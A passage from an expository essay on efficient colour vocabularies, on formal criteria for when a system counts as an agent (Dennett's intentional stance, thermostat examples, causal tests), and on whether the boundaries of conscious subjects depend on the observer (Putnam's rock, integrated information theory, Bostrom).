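Here M is the speaker's impression of a colour, W is the word, and U is the colour the speaker wants to convey. The complexity, I(M; W), is the number of bits about the impression that the word retains. The accuracy, I(W; U), is the number of bits the word gives a listener about the colour. The number β sets how much complexity is worth accepting for one more bit of accuracy. Varying β traces out the greatest accuracy any vocabulary can have at each level of complexity.

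A toy example has six equally common colours arranged in a ring. The speaker's impression is the correct colour with probability ⅓ and each of the two neighbouring colours with probability ⅓.

| Vocabulary | Complexity (bits) | Accuracy (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| One word for everything | 0 | 0 |
| Two words, each for three neighbouring colours | 1 | 0.39 |
| Two words that alternate around the ring | 1 | 0.08 |
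| Three words, each for two neighbouring colours | 1.58 | 0.67 |
| Six words | 2.58 | 1 |

Both two-word vocabularies have the same complexity, but the one that groups neighbours is almost five times as accurate. This rules out most ways of dividing the ring. It doesn't determine how many words to have, because each additional word increases both accuracy and complexity. It also doesn't determine where to cut the ring, since all three ways of cutting it in half score the same.

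Zaslavsky and colleagues made the same kind of calculation for 330 colour samples and compared the limit with data on English and the 110 languages of the World Color Survey, which recorded how speakers in mostly non-industrial societies name colours. Many of the languages lay close to the limit, at points ranging from simple vocabularies to more complex ones. Most also did better than artificial versions made by shifting every category around the circle of hues. The space of colours that people can distinguish is less even than the toy ring, so some places to divide it are better than others.

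This is better evidence for a convergent preference than a list of similar words would be, because the researchers derived the limit from stated needs and then compared it with many languages. But those needs are human. The calculation uses a standard model of which colours look alike to people, and Zaslavsky and colleagues estimated how often speakers need each colour from the naming data themselves. A bee sees ultraviolet but not red, so the same method would give it different categories. Efficient colour words therefore depend on the eyes and needs assumed in the calculation, whereas natural latents are the same for any two observers who have them.

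People with the same colour vision can divide colours into words in several good ways. Russian has separate basic words for light blue and dark blue, while English has one basic word for both. The Russian words are more precise, but their speakers have one more distinction to maintain. Which vocabulary scores better depends on the choice of β, the weight given to precision relative to simplicity.

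## When a system can be described as an agent

People see goals even in moving triangles, so the impression that something is an agent is weak evidence that it is one. A better test, proposed by Daniel Dennett, is whether treating the thing as an agent helps us predict what it will do. With what he calls the physical stance, we predict a chess computer's moves from its circuits and the laws of physics. With the design stance, we assume that it will run its program as its makers intended. With the intentional stance, we treat it as a rational agent that knows the rules and wants to win, so we expect a good move. The intentional stance is riskier, because the computer may play badly, but predicting this way takes far less work.

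### Real patterns

This can make beliefs and goals sound like mere conveniences. Dennett (1991), in *Real Patterns*, replied that a way of predicting can succeed only if the world has some order to exploit. His simplest example is a picture of 900 dots. A program prints them in alternating runs of ten black and ten white, but gets some wrong. Listing every dot takes 900 bits. If only nine dots are wrong, giving the rule and the positions of the errors, at about 10 bits each, takes fewer bits. If a quarter are wrong, the best code needs about 730 bits plus the rule. If each dot is as likely to be wrong as right, the rule saves nothing. Dennett counts a pattern as real if some description of the data is shorter than the full list, whether or not anyone has found that description.

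The same data can contain more than one real pattern. Suppose Jones and Brown bet at even odds on the next dot in a series. Jones uses a simple rule that is right 75% of the time, so he wins half his stake per bet on average. Brown has found further order in what Jones treats as noise, so he is right 95% of the time and wins nine-tenths of his stake per bet on average. But if Brown's calculations take twice as long, Jones can place two bets for each of Brown's and make slightly more money. Neither is mistaken about the series. In nature, evolution mostly determines how much effort accuracy is worth. Dennett uses William Wimsatt's example of a bird that hunts insects one at a time and an anteater that treats ants as a mass spread over an area.

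The intentional stance can save an enormous amount of calculation. Gliders and other patterns in the Game of Life can serve as parts of a general-purpose computer, which could run a chess program. One design would cover about ten trillion cells. An observer who knew the Game of Life's rule could in principle calculate every cell exactly, through hundreds of thousands of steps, but could work out a likely next move in their head after realising that the cells were playing chess.

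Dennett thinks that two interpretations of a person could be equally reliable over the long run and still disagree about something as important as whether she will kill herself. He thinks there might be no further fact about which one described her real beliefs. The philosopher Donald Davidson had compared rival interpretations to the Fahrenheit and Celsius scales, but the comparison doesn't fit this case, because converting a temperature from one scale to the other never changes a prediction.

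Dennett's conclusion depends on interpreters who tolerate errors to save effort. In a note to The Bactra Review's review of *Brainchildren*, the reviewer cites Shalizi and Crutchfield's proof that causal states, the simplest states that predict as well as possible, are essentially unique. The reviewer declines to say what this means for Dennett's conclusion. He still seems right about observers with limited time and computing power, which include all organisms.

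Dennett's definition doesn't explain which properties of a system make the intentional stance succeed. The philosopher Jerry Fodor thought that beliefs must be structures in the brain that can be seen in behaviour, just as the program's rule can be seen despite the misprinted dots. Dennett answers that a different process can produce much the same bars, by starting with a blurred pattern and repeatedly changing small patches of dots to their majority colour. Selection can likewise produce behaviour that follows a sensible rule even if the rule is not written anywhere in the animal, just as birds' wings conform to the principles of aerodynamics. If he is right, the success of the stance reveals little about a system's internal workings. Researchers who have tried to make the stance precise therefore disagree about whether to examine a system's behaviour, its internal states or its responses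 to experiments.

### A thermostat as an agent or a device

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, start from a record of a system's inputs and outputs and calculate the probability that an agent produced it. They assume that someone has already identified the system. A device is a rule that leads directly from inputs to outputs. An agent is a goal combined with a model of the environment, from which one can work out the best action at each step. They begin by giving agents and devices equal probability, so that

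P(agent | record) = P(record | agents) / [P(record | agents) + P(record | devices)]

where each term on the right is an average over many possible agents or devices.

They tried this on an object that moves around a grid containing walls and four coloured balloons. The only possible goals were to reach one of the balloons. The table gives the negative logarithm of each path's probability. The explanation with the lower number is better, and each difference of 1 multiplies the odds in its favour by about 2.7.

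| Path | Device | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Runs in circles for 25 steps | 18.0 | 37.5 |
| Goes straight to a balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 |
| Reaches a balloon in 66 steps instead of 36 | 83.5 | 72.0 |
| Turns whenever it meets a wall | 20.1 | 45.6 |
| Heads for one balloon, then for another | 64.5 | 30.3 |
| Moves at random for 100 steps | 141.6 | 144.1 |

The straight path favours an agent by more than 900 to 1. The path that changes direction looks like an agent's only because the calculation allowed agents to switch goals. When Orseau and colleagues removed that option, the agent score rose to 92.1 and the device became the better explanation. Avoiding walls was not one of the four goals, though the object that turns at walls might seem to want to avoid them.

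Dennett described the thermostat as the simplest artefact that can sustain the intentional stance. Orseau and colleagues consider it a borderline case, because "heat when it is cold" and "keep the temperature near the setting" are about equally simple. A simplified version of their calculation shows how easily the result can change. In this version, a thermostat receives ten cold readings and ten warm ones, and turns the heater on after every cold reading and off after every warm one. If we model it as a device, it has a separate unknown probability of turning the heater on after each kind of reading. Averaging over all values of that probability gives ten identical outputs a probability of 1/11, so the whole record has a probability of 1/121. If we model it as an agent that aims to keep the temperature near the setting, the only unknown is the chance that it picks the best action, and the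 record has a probability of 1/21.

If the only two goals on the list are "near the setting" and "as hot as possible", the average for agents is about 1/42, and the thermostat has a 74% chance of being an agent. Adding eight more goals that fit the record badly lowers the chance to 37%.

If the switch is stuck, the heater is on after all twenty readings. The probability of this record, given that the system is a device, is again 1/121. The goal "as hot as possible" fits every output, so the broken thermostat also has a 74% chance of being an agent when someone includes this trivial goal in the list of two. Besides the goals, someone has to specify the system's boundary, a model of what the heater does, and the initial probability of each goal and device before doing the calculation.

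An observer can avoid choosing a list of goals and devices by allowing every one that a computer program can specify, and treating shorter programs as more probable. But a device's program can include a general method for turning goals into actions, so describing any agent as a device takes at most a fixed number of extra bits. Orseau and colleagues suggest also penalising computing time, which makes such devices less probable. However, the agent description isn't penalised for the time its planning takes, so everything may start to look like an agent. To compensate, they propose doubling the penalty for the length of a goal. These adjustments are reasonable, but the observer still has to choose them.

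### Beliefs and goals that fit the behaviour

Biehl and Virgo (2022), in *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs*, start with a machine whose workings they know and a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), which is a decision problem with hidden states, observations and rewards. They then check whether the machine can be interpreted as solving the problem. Each of the machine's internal states must correspond to a set of beliefs about the hidden state, and these beliefs must change with each input as Bayes' theorem requires. The machine's output must also be the best action given those beliefs.

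In their example, the machine's state is a number from 0 to 1, which they interpret as its probability that the hidden state is 1 rather than 2. At 0, the machine is certain that the hidden state is 2. It then takes an action that makes the two hidden states equally likely. Suppose the next input has probability 1/5 if the hidden state is now 1 and 3/5 if it is 2. Bayes' theorem gives a probability of (1/5) / (1/5 + 3/5) = 1/4 for hidden state 1, and the machine does move to 0.25. The interpretation is consistent if the machine's new state matches Bayes' theorem in this way for every state and every input that the model allows.

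The beliefs must be consistent, but they need not be correct, and the hidden states need not exist. A thermostat that remembers only its last reading easily meets this requirement. We can interpret its two states as certainty that the room is cold and certainty that it is warm, and say that it receives a reward for heating only a cold room. Its internal states equally support interpreting it as playing a game in which someone shows it a coin and rewards it for answering "on" to heads and "off" to tails.

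In *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025) start from what a system would do in response to every possible series of inputs. They ask which combinations of a goal and an environment would make this behaviour optimal, where the goal is always to achieve some kind of success at least once. Usually there are many such combinations. They prove that any behaviour without randomness is the only optimal behaviour for at least one of them. One can construct this combination by imagining an environment in which any departure from the system's behaviour makes success permanently impossible. The result applies to a stuck thermostat as well as a working one.

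Being optimal for some goal therefore can't distinguish agents from other systems. McGregor and colleagues point out that any attempt to detect agents from behaviour, such as that of Orseau and colleagues, must overcome this difficulty. They also acknowledge that they can't yet rank one attribution above another.

Observers also find it hard to separate a system's beliefs from its goals. Suppose a system needs to succeed only once. Its first attempt succeeds nine times in ten, and success leads to room X while failure leads to room Y. The next attempt requires action A in room X and action B in room Y, but the system can't tell the rooms apart. It should always choose B, because its choice matters only if the first attempt failed. An observer who thought the system wanted to succeed on the second attempt would conclude that it believed it was in room Y, although room X is nine times as likely.

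### Changing the consequences of an action

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines agents as systems that would act differently if their actions had different effects on the world. A rock that blocks a pipe isn't an agent, even if it fits perfectly, because its size wouldn't change if the pipe were wider. The paper's method uses the results of experiments that intervene on a chosen set of variables to identify which variables are decisions and which are the goals of those decisions.

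The paper illustrates the method with a mouse on ice that can go left or right. The mouse slips in the wrong direction a quarter of the time, and the cheese is on the right nine times in ten. Going right therefore finds the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7. If the experimenters start putting the cheese mostly on the left, and the mouse has enough trials to learn this, it will go left. It will also go left if the cheese stays mostly on the right but the ice makes it slip three times in four. But if finding the cheese no longer depends on where the mouse ends up, changes in the ice will stop affecting its choice. The method therefore identifies getting the cheese as the goal and the mouse's position as only a means.

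To test a thermostat this way, we can replace the heater with a cooler. The thermostat will still turn the cooler on when the room is cold, so the thermostat isn't an agent by this definition. But designers who knew about the cooler would have given the thermostat the opposite rule. Kenton and colleagues conclude that the thermostat together with the process that created it is an agent. They make the same distinction between a trained AI system whose rule no longer changes and the training that produced it.

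The stuck switch fails this test whatever goal we invent for it, because the system has to respond to a change. But whoever applies the test still has to choose the variables, change them separately, give the system a chance to learn about each change, and decide how much of the system's history to include. Natural selection is a creation process too, so an insect with a fixed response to light might fail the test by itself but pass if we include its ancestors. Selection would have favoured a different response if light had different consequences. This is similar to Okasha's reason for attributing goals to organisms whose traits evolved to serve a single purpose.

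The method distinguishes ordinary variables, such as the mouse's position, from mechanism variables, such as how slippery the ice is. Mechanism variables determine how the ordinary ones depend on each other. But the method has no rule for deciding which variables are mechanisms. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) explains that one can write essentially the same causal model with or without mechanism variables, and that the method finds an agent only in the version that has them.

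### Whether agency depends on a frame

In *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) adopt a definition with four conditions: an agent is an individual, is the source of its own actions, has goals, and adapts its behaviour to pursue them. They argue that deciding whether a system meets each condition always requires a choice, and they call the four choices together a reference frame.

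Niels Bohr gave an example that applies to individuality. We can treat a stick that a person is wielding as part of the person or as part of the surroundings, depending on the activity. Whether a system is the source of its actions depends on which variables are in the causal model, as Kenton and colleagues accept. Whether it has goals depends on a principle for excluding meaningless ones. A goal that rates all outcomes equally fits any behaviour, and one could say that a rock has the goal of convincing everyone it is a rock. Whether a system adapts depends on which changes count. A thermostat changes its output when the room gets cold, but it follows the same rule throughout.

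Abel and colleagues conclude that any measurement of agency is relative to a frame, and they describe the choices that make up a frame as arbitrary. They present this as a philosophical argument and leave a formal definition of frames to later work.

They make a good case that choices are necessary, but it doesn't follow that no frame is better than another. Speed also depends on a frame of reference, yet a passenger on a train and someone on the platform can convert each other's measurements, and they agree about whether two trains will collide. Some disagreements about agency disappear in a similar way when we describe them fully. In every frame, the thermostat changes its output when the room gets cold and keeps its rule when a cooler replaces the heater. A person and a person with a stick are different systems, so different answers about them don't conflict.

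Goals are more difficult because the rival descriptions concern the same behaviour of the same system. But some descriptions are less useful than others. Saying that a rock wants to convince people it is a rock doesn't help us predict where it will roll, because we would first need physics to work out what a rock does. Abel and colleagues mention predictive or explanatory power as a possible basis for choosing a frame. They leave open which principles for choosing are defensible, so they haven't shown that every choice is equally good.

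### What could narrow the choice

Preferring simple goals rules out goals tailored to the behaviour. A goal that specifies everything a system must do is at least as long as a description of what it does, so it compresses nothing. But two simple goals can fit the same behaviour equally well. In Orseau and colleagues' formula, an agent's probability of choosing wrongly can be anything from 0 to 1, so a heater switch stuck on could want the room as hot as possible, or it could want the room as cold as possible and always choose the wrong action. Armstrong and Mindermann argued in 2018 that a preference for simplicity is not enough to infer what an irrational agent wants. To choose between such goals, we have to assume that agents are mostly rational, as Dennett does when he takes the intentional stance.

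Predictive success narrows the choice further if the predictions cover new circumstances. In an ordinary house, "it wants 20 degrees" and "it turns on when it is cold" predict a thermostat's behaviour equally well. If a cooler replaces the heater, the thermostat will still turn on when it is cold, so only the second description remains accurate. When a person moves into a house with different heating controls, a rule about which button she presses will soon fail, but if we know she wants to be warm, we can predict that she will find the right one. The causal test is therefore also a test of prediction under changed conditions, and by both tests the person is better treated as an agent and the thermostat as a device.

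This suggests a partial answer to the question Dennett left open. Ten buttons can be connected to ten functions in 3,628,800 ways. A table of what the person ends up pressing in each arrangement would be enormous. A short description would need to include something that learns what the buttons do and uses this to make the room warm. The intentional stance succeeds across so many arrangements because something in her keeps track of the consequences of her actions. The thermostat's designers worked out the consequences in advance, so the stance works for it only in the conditions they planned for.

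Someone still has to decide which changes of circumstance matter. A tenant whose heating system never changes loses nothing by saying that the thermostat wants the room at 20 degrees, but an engineer who replaces heaters with coolers needs to describe the thermostat as a device. Observers with limited time who face the same range of changes therefore have a reason to treat the same systems as agents. If Dennett is right about Jones and Brown, these observers may still attribute different beliefs and desires to those agents.

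## Whether the boundary of a conscious subject can depend on the observer

One biologist can describe an ant colony as a single agent and another can describe it as thousands, and both can be right, because agency depends partly on the frame of reference. It is harder to say that pain does too. If a rabbit has its leg in a trap, most people think there is a fact about whether the rabbit suffers, however anyone divides up the field. Philosophers call a being conscious, or a conscious subject, if there is something it is like to be that being.

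The difficulty comes from three claims that each seem reasonable:

- Whether something is conscious does not depend on how anyone describes it.
- Consciousness depends only on how the parts of a system are organised, meaning how they affect one another.
- Observers partly choose what the parts of a system are, and the choice can change which organisation they find.

If observers choose the parts, and the organisation of the parts determines what is conscious, then observers partly determine what is conscious. So at least one of the claims must be false or too broad.

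Most functionalists, who think a mind consists in the right organisation, deny that observers have this much freedom. The philosopher John Searle and others deny that organisation is enough. Hardly anyone says that consciousness depends on the describer, partly because that view may lead to an endless regress. *If physics is an information science, what is an observer?* (2011) proposes that physical systems can be defined only relative to observers, but an observer is a physical system too. If a mind existed only once an observer had drawn its boundary, that observer's mind would need another observer, and so on. An organism might draw its own boundary, as an immune system does, but then the boundary would be a fact about the organism.

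### Putnam's rock

In 1988 the philosopher Hilary Putnam argued that one can find almost any organisation in almost any object. His argument concerns finite automata, abstract machines with a list of states and rules for moving between them. *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?* (Chalmers, 1996) goes through the argument step by step.

A rock's states can be matched to those of an automaton that alternates between A and B. Radiation and gravity from outside keep changing the rock slightly, so between 12:00 and 12:07 it is never in exactly the same state twice. If s₁ is the collection of exact states it passes through in the first minute, s₂ those of the second, and so on up to s₇, we can define *a* as "s₁, s₃, s₅ or s₇" and *b* as "s₂, s₄ or s₆". The rock then goes through *a*, *b*, *a*, *b*, *a*, *b*, *a*, just as the automaton alternates between A and B. The same method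 works for any automaton without inputs, so if running the right automaton is enough to have a mind, every rock has one.

Chalmers objects that an automaton's rules specify what would happen in other circumstances as well as what does happen. If the sun had come out at 12:03, the rock might have gone from *b* to something that is neither *a* nor *b*. The automaton may also have states that it doesn't reach on this occasion, say C followed by D, and Putnam's method doesn't match these to anything in the rock. Chalmers doesn't rely on the complaint that states like *a* and *b* are unnatural, because he doubts that anyone can distinguish natural from unnatural states objectively.

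These conditions are easy to meet. Chalmers shows that anything containing a clock and a dial implements every automaton that takes no inputs. The clock goes reliably from one state to the next, and the dial has many settings, which supply the extra states. Adding inputs does not fully solve this problem. For example, one machine might always output 0, while another tests whether each number it receives is prime and then outputs 0 either way. If the simple machine also has a dial and keeps a list of its inputs, it counts as implementing the prime tester.

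Chalmers therefore requires states to have parts. In his combinatorial state automaton, each state is a list of values, like the numbers in a grid, and rules determine how each value depends on the others. A system that implements the automaton needs a separate part for each value, and the parts must affect one another as the rules specify for every combination of values. A system could meet these conditions trivially only by copying the whole previous state into every part at every step. With three parts, such a system would grow by a factor of 3¹⁰⁰, or about 5 × 10⁴⁷, in 100 steps.

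This is a convincing reason to deny that a rock has a mind, but it depends heavily on what counts as a part. Chalmers stipulates that each part must occupy its own region of space. Without a condition like this, one could define the "parts" by arbitrary features of the whole, and the requirement would not rule out anything new. He concedes that this condition may be too strict, since a computer with virtual memory moves a value from place to place. So he excludes the rock by taking the division of space into regions as given.

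Others doubt that unrealised possibilities can matter to experience at all. In *Counterfactuals cannot count*, Bishop (2002) argues that over a limited time every open system goes through the same sequence of states as a running program, which is a weaker claim than Putnam's. Tim Maudlin had raised a related puzzle about how blocking an idle connection in a brain could end an experience, when it changes only what would have happened. Chalmers answers that a videotape of his life could show the same sequence of states without thinking. Both intuitions have some force. But the rock goes through the program's sequence only under a mapping that someone has made to fit, so Bishop's result is much less worrying for anyone who restricts which mappings count.

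Searle claimed that his wall runs the word processor WordStar under a suitable interpretation, and concluded that computation is relative to an observer. Schweizer agrees that observers ascribe computations to systems, and concludes that we should reject the version of the computational theory of mind that this threatens. Chalmers grants only that most systems implement several automata, so an observer can choose which to describe but can't make a false description true. Shagrir argues that one system could implement several complex automata at once and so might have several minds. Chalmers accepts this for a computer that runs two sufficiently complex AI programs. On his view, the number of minds doesn't depend on the observer, though it may differ from the number of objects.

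### Too many thinkers

Even in a living person, it is hard to say exactly which atoms make up the thinker. In 1980 the philosopher Peter Unger pointed out that a cloud has no sharp edge, so many slightly different collections of droplets could equally well be the cloud. He called this the problem of the many, and it also applies to people. If 20 atoms at the edge of your brain are borderline cases, including or leaving out each one gives 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 collections, which differ by at most 20 atoms out of about 10²⁶. If one collection can think because of its organisation, the others should be able to think too, since their organisation is almost the same, and there would be more than a million thinkers where we normally count one.

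A common reply is that "brain" is vague. However we make it precise, exactly one collection of atoms counts as your brain, so it is true that you have one brain. This works well for mountains, because nothing about Kilimanjaro depends on where a surveyor draws its edge, but less well for pain, because making a word more precise shouldn't change how many things are in pain. David Lewis suggested that in ordinary life we count things that overlap almost completely as one. Unger later took the problem as support for an immaterial mind, which has no atoms to choose between.

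### Whether a country could be conscious

The boundary could also be much too small. In *If Materialism Is True, the United States Is Probably Conscious*, Schwitzgebel (2014) argues that large groups of people have the features usually associated with consciousness by materialists, who think it depends entirely on how matter is organised. He starts with imaginary aliens. A "supersquid" has a brain spread over a thousand tentacles, which can detach and swim off while exchanging light signals. An "anthead" looks like a woolly mammoth and appreciates Shakespeare, but ten million insects in its head and hump do the work of neurons. If both behave as intelligently as we do, denying that they are conscious looks like prejudice. So the parts of a subject need not touch and may themselves be animals.

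The United States then seems to qualify. It has about 300 million people, each with about 100 million light-sensitive cells per eye. If one in 300 of those cells is responding to something people have done, the country has about 10¹⁴ connections between people, roughly as many as a brain has between neurons. It also pursues goals, responds to threats, counts its own members and negotiates with other countries. Schwitzgebel leaves open whether its roads and computers belong to its body or to its environment.

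Several philosophers sent Schwitzgebel objections. Fred Dretske thought the country's representations depend on the purposes of conscious people, as a thermometer's do. Schwitzgebel replies that citizens are parts of their country, whereas a thermometer's users are outside it. Dennett thought calling the country conscious would be misleading rather than simply false, because it is so unlike a person. Dennett's view comes close to making consciousness a matter of useful description. Chalmers suggested, without endorsing the idea, that the country's abilities might come mainly from individual people's abilities and only slightly from their interactions, as if two people sat inside a mammoth and steered it by talking. Schwitzgebel replies that animals also rely on capable subsystems, such as the part of a rabbit's visual system that detects snakes.

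The number of connections is weak evidence that a country is conscious, because a huge download also moves a lot of information and nobody thinks it is conscious. Schwitzgebel recognises this and puts more weight on how the country uses information. He also says that he may have given materialists a challenge rather than a reason to believe that countries are conscious. The challenge is to find a condition for consciousness that rabbits and clever aliens meet and countries don't, and to justify it by something other than the wish to exclude countries.

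One proposed rule is that no conscious being can have conscious parts. Putnam adopted a version for pain in 1965 so that a swarm of bees would not count as feeling pain. Ned Block objected that if tiny conscious creatures took over the work of your neurons, the rule would make you unconscious, even though you would go on talking as before. Kammerer defends a different principle in *How a Materialist Can Deny That the United States is Probably Conscious* (2015). Schwitzgebel replies in *Is the United States Phenomenally Conscious?* that this principle may not exclude actual groups, makes a group's consciousness depend on details inside its members, and seems ad hoc.

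### The maximum of integrated information

Integrated information theory (IIT), developed by the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi, offers an exact boundary for every subject. *Agency and Integrated Information in a Minimal Sensorimotor Model*, by Aguilera, Alquézar and Bedia, outlines the calculation as it stood in 2018. The calculation first measures how strongly the present state of a set of elements constrains the set's own past and future states. It then divides the set in two, cuts the influence between the halves, and measures how much this changes those constraints. The integrated information, Φ, is the change made by the least disruptive cut. The full calculation also does this for each group of elements inside the set. Finally, it compares Φ across all overlapping sets. By the exclusion postulate, only the set with the largest Φ is a subject, and the sets that overlap it have no experience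 of their own.

A simplified version shows what Φ measures. Suppose two bits swap values at every step. If all their states are equally likely, the present state gives 2 bits of information about the next one. Replacing the signal from one bit to the other with noise leaves only 1 bit of information. This cut loses 1 bit, so Φ = 1. If each bit instead keeps its own value, the present state still gives 2 bits of information about the next one, but a cut between the bits loses none of it, so Φ = 0 and they don't form a whole.

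Exclusion would settle the earlier cases. You would be whichever of the million collections of atoms in your brain has the largest Φ. The United States would not be conscious as long as each citizen's brain had a larger Φ than the country. Exclusion also depends only on the system itself, so if it worked, the boundary of a subject would be strictly intrinsic.

Integrated information theory's exclusion postulate, which says that among overlapping systems only the one with the highest Φ is conscious, has odd consequences for brains that divide or merge. Suppose a whole brain has a Φ of 30 and each hemisphere alone would have 10. As a surgeon gradually cuts the fibres between the hemispheres, the whole brain's Φ falls. When it drops from 10.1 to 9.9, one subject becomes two, although the tissue has hardly changed. If surgeons instead joined two people's brains with more and more fibres, at some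 point both people would cease to exist as subjects and a single new subject would begin. Schwitzgebel describes a similar problem for an election. With enough voters and ballot measures, the country's Φ could exceed that of a brain, and one more ballot would then make every voter unconscious without changing what any of them said.

In a small model by Aguilera and colleagues, a sensor, a motor and an environment influence one another in a loop, and the motor also acts directly on the sensor. All three together have the largest Φ when this direct connection is weak, but the sensor and motor alone do when it is strong. At a strength of about 1.1, the maximum shifts back and forth between these two groupings, because Φ depends on the system's current state. Aguilera and colleagues suggest that such shifts are a sign of agency, since the agent is opening and closing its connection with the environment.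 If Φ also determines the boundary of a conscious subject, that boundary would repeatedly expand to include part of the subject's surroundings and then contract.

More than one set may also tie for the highest Φ. Suppose bits A and C both copy B at each step, and B becomes 1 if A and C differ. With C held fixed, A and B have a simplified Φ of 1, and by symmetry so do B and C. All three together have a Φ of 0, because C carries the same information as A and we can cut A's input without losing anything. The two best sets tie and share B, so the exclusion rule doesn't single one out. Exact ties of this kind should be rare in a brain. In 2023 Jake Hanson and Sara Walker reported a more serious problem with the 2014 version of the theory. Its intermediate steps often have several equally good solutions, and Φ for the same system can be zero or positive depending on which ones are used. A later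 version adds rules for breaking ties.

Φ also depends on the choice of elements. If we describe the swapping bits by the value of the first bit and by whether the two agree, the first bit has no effect on agreement, which never changes. Cutting the connection from the first bit to agreement therefore makes no difference, so Φ falls from 1 to 0. It is also 0 if we look only at every second step. Tononi proposes maximising Φ over timescales and groupings too, which would select the single step. But the search must still start from a list of basic elements, just as Chalmers's conditions must start from regions of space.

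### Subjects inside subjects

Many functionalists would rather give up the idea that a conscious subject has an exact boundary. If organisation comes in degrees and at several levels, a subject can have a vague edge and contain other subjects. An anthead and the insects inside it could then all be conscious, and holding a vote could not end anyone's experience. But there would be no definite answer to whether some systems feel anything. Many people find that as hard to accept as the idea that there could be no definite answer to how many things exist.

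In the 2019 book *Combining Minds*, Luke Roelofs defends the idea that one mind can consist of others. William James had objected in 1890 that a hundred separate feelings don't add up to a further feeling that belongs to them all. Roelofs replies that a whole can share the experiences of its parts, just as a house is partly blue if one of its walls is. Any whole with a conscious part therefore has some experience, but its experiences may be more or less unified. Two strangers on a bus form a whole that has both their experiences, but those experiences are barely connected. The halves of an ordinary brain constantly affect each other, so they form a unified mind.

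On this view, an observer has nothing to decide about where experience stops. But anyone counting unified minds must still choose how much connection is enough for unity, as Simon had to choose a threshold for heat flow between cubicles.

### Stoica's puzzle about observers

All these accounts depend on the assumption that the world's basic parts are already given. Stoica (2025), in *What makes you an observer?*, argues that structure alone (relations and dynamics) cannot determine those parts. As with quantum subsystems, many sets of quantities can serve as positions and momenta without changing the form of the Hamiltonian. Some of the resulting descriptions contain a structure exactly like your brain, with the same memories but different surroundings. If you remember a red apple on the kitchen table, the same memory exists in other descriptions where the apple is green or absent.

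Stoica (2023), in *Are observers reducible to structures?*, argues that if every structure organised identically to us were an observer, their memories would be no better than random guesses. Since we do know things about the world, he concludes that most of these structures are not observers, and that the difference must come from something beyond structure, the intrinsic nature of whatever has it.

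One possible objection is that natural selection favours brains with accurate memories. Stoica answers that selection may soon destroy a structure with false memories, but other descriptions will then contain infinitely many more such structures. This answer seems right, because selection works on populations within one description and doesn't favour one description over another.

The claim about random guesses is more doubtful. It requires weighting the descriptions, and Stoica uses a uniform measure that makes all the possible surroundings equally probable. Quantum theory doesn't assign probabilities to these descriptions, just as it doesn't assign them to the different realms of decoherent histories. Stoica can respond that without any weights we would still have no reason to trust our memories. His argument better supports the more modest conclusion that some fact beyond the abstract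 structure has to single out the real positions. Connecting that fact with sentience is a further step. A physicist could accept the fact as one more basic fact about matter and deny that the structures in other descriptions exist at all.

### Counting subjects

The number of subjects matters morally if each one's suffering counts. In *Quantity of experience*, Bostrom (2006) asks whether two brains in exactly the same state have two experiences (Duplication) or share one (Unification). If Unification is true, copying a brain that is in agony adds no pain. If the universe is also infinite, every possible brain state almost certainly occurs somewhere, so nobody can cause or prevent any pain. Bostrom thinks we should reject Unification because of these consequences.

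He also argues that Unification would undermine science in an infinite universe. Most observers who measure the background radiation get its true temperature of about 2.7 kelvins, but a few get 3.1 by mistake. A reading of 2.7 is good evidence because such readings are much more common if the true temperature is 2.7. Under Unification, each possible experience counts only once, so correct and mistaken readings would be equally common.

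To find out when one mind becomes two, Bostrom imagines a computer that supports a conscious mind. He divides every wire lengthwise, first with an imaginary line, then with a thin sheet of insulation, and finally by moving the halves apart. An imaginary line can't create a mind, and the insulated halves already work separately before he moves them, so the second mind must appear when the insulation is added. Before then, no current was crossing the line, but if something had blocked the upper half of a wire, current would have flowed around the obstacle through the lower half. The insulation prevents this and lets the two halves respond differently to different inputs.

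This suggests an answer to the problem of the many. The million collections of atoms in your brain share the same neurons, so they can't respond independently and shouldn't count as a million minds. Like Chalmers's reply to Putnam, this answer requires unrealised possibilities to matter, but the subject doesn't need an exact edge.

Bostrom thinks that the number of experiences could even be a fraction. If each component of a computer works correctly 99% of the time, a run of 1,000 operations will be error-free about once in 23,000 attempts. An error-free run would produce an experience if the components were perfectly reliable, but would only imitate the computation by chance if their outputs were random. Bostrom finds a sharp cut-off between these cases implausible, so he proposes that an intermediate case might contain, say, 0.85 of a mind. If the experience were a pain, it would feel the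 same, but there would be less of it, just as there is less when one person has the pain than when two do. He also mentions the alternative that it is indeterminate whether the computer runs the program at all.

Doubrovinski's informational criterion can help with this kind of counting. The test is to change one of two exact copies and check whether the change reaches the other, which would detect Bostrom's insulation. But the test also separates two copies of a file on a hard disk, so it can count candidate subjects without showing that any of them feels pain.

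Natural selection provides another kind of evidence. If pain evolved because it makes animals protect themselves, we should expect it in things that selection has shaped to act as a unit, such as a rabbit, and not in half a rabbit or a herd of deer. But such a history can't be required for pain, because a copied brain in agony would matter whether or not it had ancestors. Nor is it sufficient. A well-policed honeybee colony has the unity of purpose that Okasha requires for goals, but it doesn't follow that the colony feels anything. A hive of 50,000 bees contains at least 50,001 candidates for feeling pain, including the colony itself, and we would need a theory of consciousness to determine which of them suffer. If the colony feels pain only by sharing the pain of its bees, as Roelofs's view allows, then adding the colony's pain to theirs would count the same pain twice.
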